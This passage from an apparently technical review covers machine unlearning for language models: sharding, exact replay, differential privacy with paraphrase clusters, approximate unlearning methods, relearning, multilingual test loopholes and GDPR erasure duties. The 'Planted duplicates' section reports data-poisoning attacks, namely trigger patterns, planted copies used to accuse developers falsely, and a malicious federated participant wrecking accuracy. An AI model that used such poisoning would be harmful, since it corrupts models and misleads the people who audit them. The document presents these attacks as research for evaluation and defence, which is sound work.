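2. **Isolation.** The developer trains one model on each shard. The models exchange no gradients, so an example affects only its own shard's model.
3. **Slicing.** The developer divides each shard into slices. Training begins with the first slice, then continues on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on. The developer saves the parameters before adding each new slice.
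4. **Aggregation.** To answer a query, the system runs all the models and combines their outputs by a vote or an average.

To delete an example, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the parameters saved just before that slice, and retrains only that shard's model from there without the example. With ten equal shards, a single deletion requires about a tenth of the usual retraining. Slicing reduces this by up to another third on average, but requires storing more copies of the parameters.

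The time saved depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records. It was 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests. The share of images with the correct label among the model's top five guesses also fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model had seen too few examples of each of the 1,000 classes.

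Starting every shard's model from the same pretrained network reduced this loss. In a test with ten shards, the accuracy of the top guess still fell by about four points. Fine-tuning a language model resembles this arrangement, but the shared starting model is not part of any shard. If the newspaper's sentence C was in the pretraining data, every shard's model may begin with Tarrant's diagnosis in its parameters.

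### Five related examples in ten shards

Suppose that a fine-tuning set contains A and four paraphrases of it, and the developer assigns each example to one of ten shards at random. A given shard misses all five with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the expected number of shards that contain at least one is

$$10\,(1-0.9^5)\approx 4.1.$$

To remove the whole cluster, the developer must retrain about four models, rather than the one needed if all five examples were in the same shard. If 10,000 examples are split into ten equal shards, the developer must train on about 4,090 examples instead of 995.

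If the developer retrains only the model that used A, the others keep what they learned from the paraphrases. Suppose the cluster is spread across four of the ten shards, with A alone in one of them. When asked why Tarrant stopped driving, a model trained on any member of the cluster gives "epilepsy" a probability of 0.9, and a model trained on none of them gives it 0.05. The system averages the ten models' probabilities.

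| What the developer does | Cluster spread over four shards | Cluster in one shard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 | 0.135 |
| Deletes A and retrains its shard's model | 0.305 | 0.135 |
| Deletes all five and retrains every affected model | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the cluster is spread out, deleting A removes only a quarter of what the cluster added to the probability of "epilepsy". Three models have still learned the diagnosis, and "epilepsy" would probably remain the system's most likely answer, because the rest of the probability is divided among many other words. Yet the developer has carried out the method correctly, and its guarantee for A holds.

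Keeping the cluster together doesn't solve this problem, since the retrained model still learns from the four paraphrases in its shard. It does reduce the computation needed for complete removal once the developer has found all five examples. Only one of the ten models learns the diagnosis, which would benefit Tarrant, but the same arrangement would weaken the system's knowledge of any harmless fact whose sources are all in one shard.

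The developer must find and group the clusters before training, and therefore before anyone asks for a deletion. They could use recorded links between examples to put A, A′ and B in the same shard. Without a link, C would be assigned to a shard at random, with a nine-in-ten chance of being separated from the others.

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a related way to group examples, by how likely people are to request their deletion. They put the examples most likely to be withdrawn in a few small shards, so most requests affect little data. They warn that this could make predictions less fair, because people whom a model treats badly may be more likely to withdraw their data.

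When clusters are scattered across shards, sharding also stops saving time after fewer deletion requests. In the experiments, it stopped saving time when a batch contained more than about three deleted examples per shard. With 20 shards, that limit is about 60 examples, which is reached by 60 requests to delete one example each, or by 12 requests from people with five scattered examples each.

### Replaying the training run

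Sharding replaces one model with several, while *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that keeps a single model and makes its training repeatable. A fully controlled training run produces the same result every time if the starting parameters, data order and random numbers are the same. A developer who has recorded these details can go back to an earlier point in training and repeat the run from there without the forget set.

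During training, the developer writes a short record for each small batch of examples. It takes up 32 bytes and contains

- a code that identifies the examples and their order;
- the random seed and the learning rate;
- the step number and a mark showing where the parameters were updated;
- the size of the batch and a checksum.

The records contain no training text, but the developer also needs a protected list linking each code to particular examples. The developer must also keep the remaining training data available, along with the exact software, hardware and settings. The largest requirement is storage for checkpoints, which hold the model's parameters and optimiser state. X estimates about 13 gigabytes per checkpoint for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 130 gigabytes for one with 13 billion.

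To delete examples, the developer loads a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any of them. The program then repeats the recorded training steps without the forget set, using the original seeds and learning rates. The loss for a batch has to be a sum over its examples, because with an average, removing one example would change the weight of the others. If these conditions hold, the result matches, bit for bit, the model that the same procedure would have produced from the retain set alone.

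The August 2025 version of the paper demonstrated this in a small run on an ordinary processor, with an exact match in both the parameters and the optimiser's state. The parameters didn't match in another test, which started from a checkpoint already trained on some of the forget set. A later version reports exact matches for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, but none for training spread over several processors, which large models require.

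Before replaying, the August version widens a deletion request by using hashing and a nearest-neighbour search to add near-duplicates and paraphrases to the forget set. Its experiments test the replay but not the search. If the search finds A′ but misses B and C, the replay exactly reproduces a model that learned the diagnosis from B and C. The later version also states that exact replay doesn't make every fact associated with a record inaccessible.

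Widening the request makes the replay longer. If training passes through the data once in random order, a single example appears halfway through on average, so the developer has to repeat about 50 percent of the run. The earliest of five examples appears a sixth of the way through on average, so the developer has to repeat about 83 percent. With three passes, as is common in fine-tuning, the developer has to repeat about 83 percent for one example and 94 percent for five. X likewise found that scattered requests can force an almost complete replay. For a large cluster, the method's main benefit over ordinary retraining is therefore that it removes chance variation, so any difference between the old and new models comes from the deleted examples.

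### Differential privacy for one record and for five

A developer could instead limit every record's effect during training, in the hope that later deletion would matter less. Differential privacy makes this limit precise. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves chance, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes $O$,

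$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability can change by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$. For neural networks, the usual method limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients to mask any single example's contribution.

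Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a substitute for deletion because a record may still have a small effect on the model. Only $\varepsilon = 0$ would rule out any effect, and a model trained that way could learn nothing from its data.

With near-copies, the effect may not be small. Suppose that $D_0$ contains five sentences about Tarrant and that $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_5$ result from removing them one at a time. The guarantee applies to each removal, so the factors multiply:

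$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in O]\le \dots\le e^{5\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_5)\in O].$$

For $k$ records, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor of 2.7 for one record grows to $e^5 \approx 148$ for five. Suppose that a model trained without any of the sentences would reveal the diagnosis one time in 1,000. The guarantee keeps that probability below 0.3 percent if the data contains one of the sentences, but allows almost 15 percent if it contains five. With seven, the factor exceeds 1,000, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability.

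These are upper limits, and the real effect may be much smaller. The calculation is the same for five paraphrases as for five unrelated records, but paraphrases are more worrying because their gradients tend to point in similar directions. Limiting the length of each gradient doesn't stop five similar ones from adding up, and the noise that hides one of them may not hide their sum.

Developers often use a looser definition that also allows a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding the limit. This allowance also grows with the size of the cluster, and for five records at $\varepsilon = 1$, it can be as much as 86 times $\delta$.

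The developer could set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 per record, which brings the factor for five records back to $e$. But this requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The developer must also know in advance how large the clusters are, because at the same setting the factor for a cluster of 20 would be about 55.

### Protection for each person

The usual response is to protect each person's data as a whole instead of each record separately. The definition stays the same, except that $D$ and $D'$ now differ by all of one person's examples. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is 2.7 whether that person has one example or fifty. In training, the developer combines each person's gradients and then limits the length of the result, so a person with many examples has no more effect than a person with one. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, because it can learn less from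 people who contributed a lot.

This protection works well when all the copies come from the same account. If Tarrant had typed the five sentences into a chatbot herself, the developer could group them by her user number, even if they were worded differently.

If the developer groups examples by contributor and counts the reworded B with A, her actual cluster comes from two contributors, her employer and the newspaper, so the factor for her diagnosis is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ rather than 2.7. Each further newspaper or website that repeats the story multiplies the factor by 2.7.

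The developer could group texts by the person they describe instead. Then C would count as Tarrant's, but only if the developer recognised her in it before training, so the developer would still have to find every copy. A text about several people would also have to count towards each of them. Protection by contributor can't hide her diagnosis once many independent sources mention it, because a model trained this way is meant to learn what many contributors have in common.

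## Approximate unlearning when similar examples are involved

Retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive for most developers, so researchers often try to edit the existing model instead. An approximate method briefly trains the model further to cancel what it learned from a forget set, usually while using a retain set to preserve what it should keep. If a forgotten example has a paraphrase in the retain set, training to forget the example conflicts with training to preserve the paraphrase.

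### Three ways to reverse training

Gradient ascent runs the ordinary training step backwards. For an example $x$ in the forget set, it moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

The loss has no upper limit, so too many steps leave a model that writes gibberish. Most versions therefore add a term that protects the retain set $R$. The simplest, gradient difference, minimises

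$$-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}\ell(x;\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\ell(r;\theta),$$

where $F$ is the forget set and $\lambda$ is the weight on the retained examples. Other versions penalise the model for changing its predictions on retained text.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts direct preference optimization. It treats the forgotten text as a rejected answer with no preferred answer beside it. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the text's probability under the edited model and $p_0(x)$ its probability under the original one, NPO minimises

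$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The resulting step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by

$$w=\frac{2r}{1+r},\qquad r=\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

At the start $r=1$ and $w=1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is about 0.013 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 50, and training has almost stopped. This makes NPO less likely than gradient ascent to wreck the model.

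Task-vector subtraction first trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits. It then moves the original parameters the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}}-\theta).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far to go. If the copy took only one plain gradient step, this method would be gradient ascent with a different step size.

### When the retain set contains a paraphrase

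Suppose that the developer puts only sentence A in the forget set and leaves the paraphrase B in the retain set. By the inner-product rule for a single training step, raising the loss on A also raises the loss on B if their gradients agree. The retain term then lowers the loss on B, which lowers the loss on A again. If both gradients have length 1 and cosine $c$, one combined step changes the two losses by about

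$$\Delta\ell(A)=\eta\,(1-\lambda c),\qquad \Delta\ell(B)=\eta\,(c-\lambda).$$

To hold B's loss steady, $\lambda$ must equal $c$, and A's loss then rises by only $\eta(1-c^2)$. When the cosine $c$ is 0.6, this is 64 percent of the rise without a retain term, and when $c$ is 0.9, it is 19 percent. With four retained paraphrases whose cosines with A and with one another are all 0.6, A's loss rises by 49 percent of what it would without a retain term.

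Only the part of A's gradient that B doesn't share survives, and that is mostly A's exact wording and Wilma Tarrant's age. The method can therefore stop the model from reciting A but leave it able to answer questions about her diagnosis. Since Tarrant wants the diagnosis removed, the developer should not have left B in the retain set.

In practice, when the retain set has thousands of examples, B rarely appears in a batch, so gradient ascent may damage the model's memory of B for some time before the retain term repairs it. Another weakness of NPO is that its weight depends only on the probability of the forgotten text, so it slows down once A's wording has become unlikely, even if B is still likely.

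### Unlearning one version out of 51

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu and colleagues tested unlearning on examples whose paraphrases were also in the training data. They took 50 question-and-answer pairs from the PKU safety data, had a language model write 50 paraphrases of each, and added 2,450 other examples. They fine-tuned several models of one to three billion parameters on this data, then tried to unlearn only the original versions, using eight methods built from gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and training on random answers. They measured what remained with ROUGE, a score of how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

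For nearly every method, unlearning lowered the models' scores on the paraphrased questions, but the scores stayed higher than before fine-tuning. The exception damaged a model so badly that it lost its basic ability to answer. Models trained with the paraphrases also usually answered the original question better after unlearning than models trained without them.

Six of the eight methods included a term that preserved the model's behaviour on the remaining data, which included the paraphrases, so these methods were partly doing what their loss functions specified. The experiment is still realistic, because a developer who hasn't found the paraphrases would set up the training the same way.

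In another experiment, Xu and colleagues left the paraphrases out of training, unlearned the originals, and then asked the paraphrased questions. The models still answered them better than they had before fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the methods' failure to remove similar training samples, but this training set didn't contain the paraphrases. A likelier explanation is that the methods suppressed the wording they were given more than the content. If so, a reworded question can recover part of a record even when the training data contains no other copies of it.

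They also proposed a remedy based on robustness training, which teaches a model to behave the same way when its input changes slightly. The method adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the forgotten text, unlearns several new paraphrases along with the original, and penalises changes on the remaining data. Scores on the paraphrases in the training set fell to about their level before fine-tuning, with little loss of general ability. Noise alone was not enough, and the comparison has no run with paraphrases but no noise, so the paraphrases may account for most of the gain.

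This approach is appealing in practice because a developer can generate paraphrases of A without finding the ones in the training data. But a language model had also written the training paraphrases, so the new ones probably resemble them closely. A newspaper sentence like C, which starts from the bus service, may differ more from anything a model would write when asked to reword A.

### Does retraining fail too?

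Xu and colleagues also claim that retraining from scratch fails when similar samples remain. Their evidence comes from image classifiers trained on three sets of 500 small images. Each set had three target images and five near-copies of every target, made by blacking out small blocks of pixels. They then retrained without a target and used a reconstruction method to recover training images from the model. The recovered images still resembled the target when the data contained near-copies, but no longer did when it contained none.

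This is what one would expect from a correct deletion. In the CIFAR-10 set, a near-copy had only 5 percent of its blocks blacked out, so reconstructing it almost reconstructs the target. When the researchers also removed all five near-copies, the recovered image differed clearly from the target. On the clothing images, removing the near-copies as well lowered accuracy by half a percentage point compared with removing the target alone.

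The theoretical argument defines the influence of an example on a model $M$ as mutual information, the amount that knowing one tells about the other. For two similar examples $x_i$ and $x_j$, the proof starts from

$$I(x_j;M)=I(x_j;M\mid x_i)+I(x_i;x_j;M).$$

The last term is the information the two examples share about the model. Xu and colleagues say it must be positive because the examples are similar, and conclude that $x_j$ adds less once $x_i$ is known.

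The shared term can be negative even when two examples are similar. Suppose that $x_i$ is a fair coin flip, that $x_j$ agrees with it 90 percent of the time, and that the model stores only whether they differ. Knowing $x_j$ alone reveals nothing about the model, but knowing both examples determines it completely, so the shared term is about −0.47 bits. A model trained to spot discrepancies between duplicate case notes would be a practical example. It is reasonable to assume a positive term for ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrases, but the theorem depends on that assumption and follows from it in one line.

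Even if the theorem holds, it shows that retraining fails only if we also assume that a correctly unlearned model carries no information about the deleted example. If a developer never had sentence A and trained only on the newspaper's sentence C, the model would still carry information about A, because C describes the same events. By this measure, A would influence a model that was never trained on it, and no deletion of A could bring the measure to zero.

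Under the counterfactual definition, a model retrained without A carries no influence from A, regardless of what it learned from C. The image experiments, like the DUSK experiment, show that content can survive a correct deletion. Tarrant wants the content gone, so the mutual-information measure comes closer to measuring the harm to her. But it is the wrong measure of whether the developer deleted A.

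### Planted duplicates

An adversary can exploit the same confusion to accuse a developer falsely. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who adds copies of someone else's data to a public dataset, waits for a developer to train on it, and then demands deletion of the copies. The developer complies, but the originals stay in the training set, so the model still recognises the deleted data. The adversary presents this as proof that the developer lied.

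Ye and colleagues used 600 images from CIFAR-10 to test retraining a classifier without the copies of images that stayed in its training set. In one test, the copies and the originals carried a pattern that made the classifier give a chosen wrong label. The pattern worked on 99.98 percent of the deleted images before retraining and 99.96 percent after. In a test without the pattern, the retrained model correctly classified 72.2 percent of the deleted images but only 67.8 percent of new ones.

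Deduplication caught exact copies easily, and the developer could then refuse the request. The filter found only about half of the near-copies that the researchers had altered to escape it. They then assumed a developer who honours the request and also removes every original that the filter matches to a copy:

| Copies the developer detects | Accuracy on deleted images after retraining | Accuracy on new images |
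|---|---|---|
| About half | 75.9% | 68.8% |
| All | 69.5% | 67.7% |

Finding half of the copies still left the adversary a clear gap to point to, while finding all of them nearly closed it. Approximate methods did worse even when every copy was found. Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the parameters, lowered accuracy on the deleted images only from 84.1 to 83.9 percent. Training the model on wrong labels for those images reduced that accuracy to 12.5 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on new images to 11.4 percent, close to random guessing among ten classes.

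A variant of the attack aims to damage the model. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model by sending updates to a server. Ye and colleagues had a malicious participant send back copies of the shared model and later demand their removal. Removing exact copies by gradient ascent cut the shared model's accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.2 to 18.5 percent. With near-copies and a deduplication filter in place, accuracy still fell to 43.1 percent. This is an extreme case of the inner-product conflict, because the material to forget and the material to keep are nearly identical. Retraining without the malicious participant avoided the damage.

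These experiments used image classifiers and small game-like environments, not language models. But the accusation would work against a language model too, because a test for A can also detect A′.

### How paraphrased training data affect unlearning

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, asked whether a fact is harder to remove if the model learned it from several wordings. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B on two sets of invented facts, using either one text or three paraphrases for each fact. Eval-DU+ has 862 facts about 100 people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", and TOFU+ has questions and answers about 200 authors. They then unlearned a small share of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors, using one or three wordings that had not appeared in training.

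Stronger unlearning removes more of the targeted facts, but also more of the facts the model should keep. To measure this trade-off, Wu and colleagues varied the strength of unlearning and scored each resulting model on both sets of facts, again in new wordings. They divided each score by its value before unlearning, plotted the two against each other, and took the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate, and higher is better. The table averages their results over the two methods and the two numbers of unlearning texts.

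| Facts with three paraphrases in training | Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Only those to forget | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Only those to keep | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Paraphrasing the targeted facts made them harder to remove, while paraphrasing only the other facts made removal easier. Paraphrasing all the facts also made removal easier than using one text per fact. The averages show this pattern in all five columns, although a few individual results tie and one shows the opposite. Gradient difference gave the same pattern with Llama2-7B.

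The paraphrased facts also got three times as much training, because every text appeared the same number of times. The second row may therefore reflect repetition as much as varied wording. Repetition doesn't explain the last row as easily, because every fact got the extra training. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording gives the model a more orderly representation of each fact, which unlearning can target more cleanly. That fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that paraphrases tie a person's attributes to the name, but Wu and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals.

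Even where unlearning was easier, it removed most of the knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. On Eval-DU+, Llama2-7B models trained on one text per fact initially gave new wordings of the facts an average probability of 0.47. Once unlearning had lowered the average for the facts to be forgotten to 0.1, the average for the facts to keep had fallen to between 0.14 and 0.22, depending on the method. When every fact was paraphrased in the training data, the initial average was 0.68, and the facts to keep ended between 0.15 and 0.25.

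Wu and colleagues recommend paraphrasing fine-tuning data to prepare for later deletions. They don't discuss the drawback that each added paraphrase is another copy to find if the developer later decides to retrain. Their advice makes most sense for a developer who records which example each paraphrase came from.

### Facts mixed in one passage

Because real texts usually state several facts together, Wu and colleagues also trained models on whole paragraphs about each person, in three paraphrased versions, and tried to remove single facts from them. On Eval-DU+, the average area over the three models was 0.52, compared with 0.65 when each fact had its own paraphrased texts. Unlearning removed the neighbouring facts almost as fast as the target fact.

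The average rose to 0.60 when each fact in the paragraph had its own sentence, and to 0.57 when the developer wanted to forget everything about a person, so that the forget set matched whole paragraphs. The inner product probably explains this again, since facts that share sentences also share much of their gradients.

Sentence A gives Tarrant's age, job, town and diagnosis in 17 words. Removing only the diagnosis from the model is close to the hardest case in these experiments. The developer would do better to remove everything the sentence says about her, and she would be unlikely to object.

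### Why tests need reworded questions

If unlearning mostly suppresses particular wordings, a test that repeats those wordings will overstate its success. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a common testing framework for unlearning methods, cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrasing of the inputs raised supposedly unlearned models' scores tenfold. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) likewise reports that reworded questions drew out correct answers when the original questions had failed. Its test paraphrases came from three language models and its training paraphrases from a different one, which reduces the risk of testing on wordings that the method has already suppressed.

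*Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It tests each forgotten question in several wordings and keeps the worst result, so a question counts as a failure if any wording recovers the answer. It then repeats the test with a few retained questions and answers in the prompt, in case related text helps the model recall the forgotten ones. For facts the model should keep, it averages the results over the wordings instead.

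A worst-case score needs to be compared with the score of a model that never saw the data, because testing more wordings gives a model more chances to guess correctly. If a model guesses right 5 percent of the time, independently for each wording, it will get at least one of 15 wordings right 54 percent of the time.

The scoring method also matters. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with a set of invented facts and 30 without, then checked how well common measures distinguished the two groups. ROUGE had an AUC of only 0.79. An answer can get a fact wrong and still score well by matching the stock phrases around it. This is a reason for some caution about Xu and colleagues' language results.

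In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (September 2026), the broadest test so far, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues covered 25 kinds of paraphrase and 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned models on facts in one language, unlearned those facts in the same language, and measured the probability of the correct answer elsewhere. On their scale, 0 percent removed matches the model before unlearning, and 100 percent matches a model trained without the facts. They compared SimNPO (a variant of NPO), gradient difference, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on forgotten text.

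| Method | Removed, same language | Removed, question in another language | Removed, question and answer in another language | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 75% |

A developer who tested only in the original language would have judged all three methods nearly perfect. The 111 percent for gradient difference means that the model found the answers less likely than a model that had never seen them did, so it isn't a better result than 100 percent.

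Unlearning a fact in one script can leave it almost intact in another. After Skow and colleagues unlearned an author's genre using a Hindi question in Latin letters, the probability of the correct answer to that question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Changes in wording within English had a smaller effect. In one example, the probability of the correct answer after unlearning was 0.827 for a request beginning "Tell me" and 0.621 for a reordered question.

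In these experiments, unlearning in every language did more damage to retained facts and to the models' writing in other languages. Skow and colleagues instead developed a way to choose three languages out of six so that the effect spreads as far as possible. On new deletion requests, it reduced the forgotten information remaining in the other three languages by 8 to 27 percent compared with an average choice of three. In a test of written answers across six languages, however, models unlearned this way still disclosed at least part of the forgotten fact about half the time.

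### Whether later training brings the content back

Developers often fine-tune a model again after unlearning. Dorna and colleagues found that many unlearned models, when trained on the forgotten data again, learned it faster than a model that had never seen it, so the knowledge evidently remained in some form. If the next round of fine-tuning data included a surviving paraphrase such as B, which states Tarrant's diagnosis outright, it would expose the model to the diagnosis again. Even a properly retrained model would learn the diagnosis from B, but an unlearned one would probably need less exposure to it.

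More worryingly, training on harmless text can also restore forgotten material. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, concluded that text on the forgotten topic restores the most. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models trained for more steps than others. When models trained for the same number of steps and were compared at their points of greatest recovery, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In one Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

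They then ran a more controlled comparison on TOFU, the set of invented authors that TOFU+ extends. The model had to forget the names of certain authors. The test gave each author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the name. After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on either other questions about the same authors or questions in the same format about different authors. The same-format questions restored far more of the forgotten names. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, they restored some names within a few updates, while the other questions about the same authors restored none.

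Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the shared template ("The full name of the author is ...") and affects the name itself less. Training on the same template with other names makes the template likely again, which brings back the forgotten name too. Loss measurements supported this, and the gradients for the forgotten questions agreed much more with those for the same-format set.

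Because of the reversal curse, part of the difference could come from the direction of the questions rather than their format. The other questions about the same authors often gave the name and asked for the birthplace, while the test gave the birthplace and asked for the name. A fairer comparison would include text about the same authors that goes from their details to their names.

Gordon Pell's record would be the likely trigger for Tarrant. It uses the same template but contains nothing about her, so a search for leftover copies of her data would correctly exclude it. Adding records like his to the retain set protects Pell, but it may not prevent recovery of Tarrant's data. SCRUB, a method that also trains on retained data, suppressed the names soonest in these experiments and was the most vulnerable to relearning.

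Rewording the forget set helped much more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to be forgotten in varied forms before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-format text no longer brought back any names. Average performance on retained authors also rose from 0.16 to 0.31, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. Together with Xu and colleagues' results, this is fairly good evidence for including paraphrases in the forget set even when the training data contain none.

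### Small forget sets and frequent facts

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal and colleagues (2025) reported that unlearning with a random 5 percent of the forget set could work about as well as using all of it on two standard benchmarks, WMDP and MUSE. Finding every paraphrase might therefore seem unnecessary.

Gradient similarity may reconcile these results. When the examples in a forget set have similar gradients, ascent on a few of them moves the model in much the same direction as ascent on all of them. WMDP, for instance, targets broad areas of hazardous knowledge, and a random sample covers the same areas as the full set. Sentence A alone, or a question in only one script, is a narrower sample. How much of the variation in wording the forget set covers probably matters more than how many examples it contains. The searches in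 CleanSlate also suggest that size alone is a poor guide, since thousands of passages cut recitation of the requested works by only about a fifth.

A forget set containing five percent of a cluster may be enough to represent the rest, but if the developer leaves the other 95 percent in the retain set, training on those copies will partly restore the content just removed. If the aim is to remove the content, the developer should therefore leave the unused copies out of both sets.

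Facts that appeared more often in training are also harder to unlearn, according to *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025), a concurrent study that Wu and colleagues cite. This agrees with the result for facts with three paraphrases. A few well-chosen examples may be enough to show which direction to change the model in, but a fact that appeared many times probably requires a larger change, and larger changes do more damage to everything else the model learned. A diagnosis that appeared in four sentences should be easier to remove than one repeated on hundreds of websites, even if the developer used the same forget set for both.

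## What deletion law requires when copies remain

Retraining and approximate unlearning both need a forget set, and someone who makes a legal request rarely supplies a complete one. Which other examples the developer must find depends on the law the requester invokes. Data protection law covers information about a person in any wording, while copyright covers an author's wording but not the facts it expresses. Under either law, a developer who has deleted sentence A and retrained the model without it may still have to remove other versions of the sentence.

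### Personal data in any wording

Suppose that Wilma Tarrant lives in the EU. She can rely on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data protection law of the European Union (2016). It lets people require a controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase data about them. At least one of six grounds must apply:

- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
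- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data;
- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds;
- the controller has used the data unlawfully;
- another law requires the erasure;
- the controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child.

The right to erasure does not apply where the controller needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair.

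The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. B shares hardly any phrases with A, but it names Tarrant and gives her diagnosis, so it is also personal data about her. The developer can't keep B by arguing that it isn't a copy of A.

Because the diagnosis is health data, the developer must also meet one of a short list of exceptions to use it. A newspaper report of the diagnosis doesn't automatically meet one, because the person may not have chosen to make it public. If no exception applies, the fourth ground covers A, A′ and B, and possibly C.

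Article 17 mentions copies only for data that a controller has made public. That controller must take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants any "copy or replication" erased. Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must also tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Tarrant's employer erased A, it would have to tell the developer. These duties depend on how the data spread, so they wouldn't cover C if the reporter had heard the story from a neighbour.

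### Copies without a name

A looser paraphrase might say only that a Norwick bus driver gave up her job in March 2023 because of epilepsy. Tarrant's colleagues would recognize her. Under the current rules, the text is personal data if the controller or anyone else could identify her by means they are reasonably likely to use.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026), the aim was to match a recent ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. Under the narrower definition, a developer with no practical way to identify the driver might argue that the paraphrase wasn't personal data in its hands. It could then keep the members of the cluster that are hardest to find.

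In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) urged lawmakers to reject the change. They said it went beyond the court's rulings (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but the European Parliament had yet to settle its own position. On 17 November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned.

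Another part of the package would affect objections. The Commission wanted to clarify when AI developers can rely on a "legitimate interest" in using personal data. A Council of the European Union paper describes the proposed safeguards as including an unconditional right to object. The campaign group noyb strongly opposes the member states' version, which, according to noyb's *AI* (2026), refers to the existing right to object. A controller can defeat an objection under that right by showing compelling grounds. Under that version, a developer could contest Tarrant's objection sentence by sentence, and would probably have a better argument for keeping the newspaper's C than for keeping its own rewording B.

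### When a model counts as anonymous

A trained model may still contain personal data after rows are deleted from its dataset. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a model that holds only parameters isn't automatically anonymous. It says regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

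A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used in training, the probability of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model is insignificant. The probability of someone obtaining the data by asking the model questions, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They may test a public model more rigorously than one that only a company's staff can access.

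The EDPB lists the uniqueness of training records among the facts relevant to this assessment. The experiments on near-copies suggest that a developer who counts only exact copies could get it wrong. The developer might report that A occurs once, although nine light edits of it would add about as much to verbatim memorization as five or six further exact copies. Extraction would then be more likely than the count suggests.

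The developer might also test the model with only A's opening words. That could miss what the model learned from B and C, since reworded versions seem to strengthen the link between a name and the facts about it. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that kind of attack.

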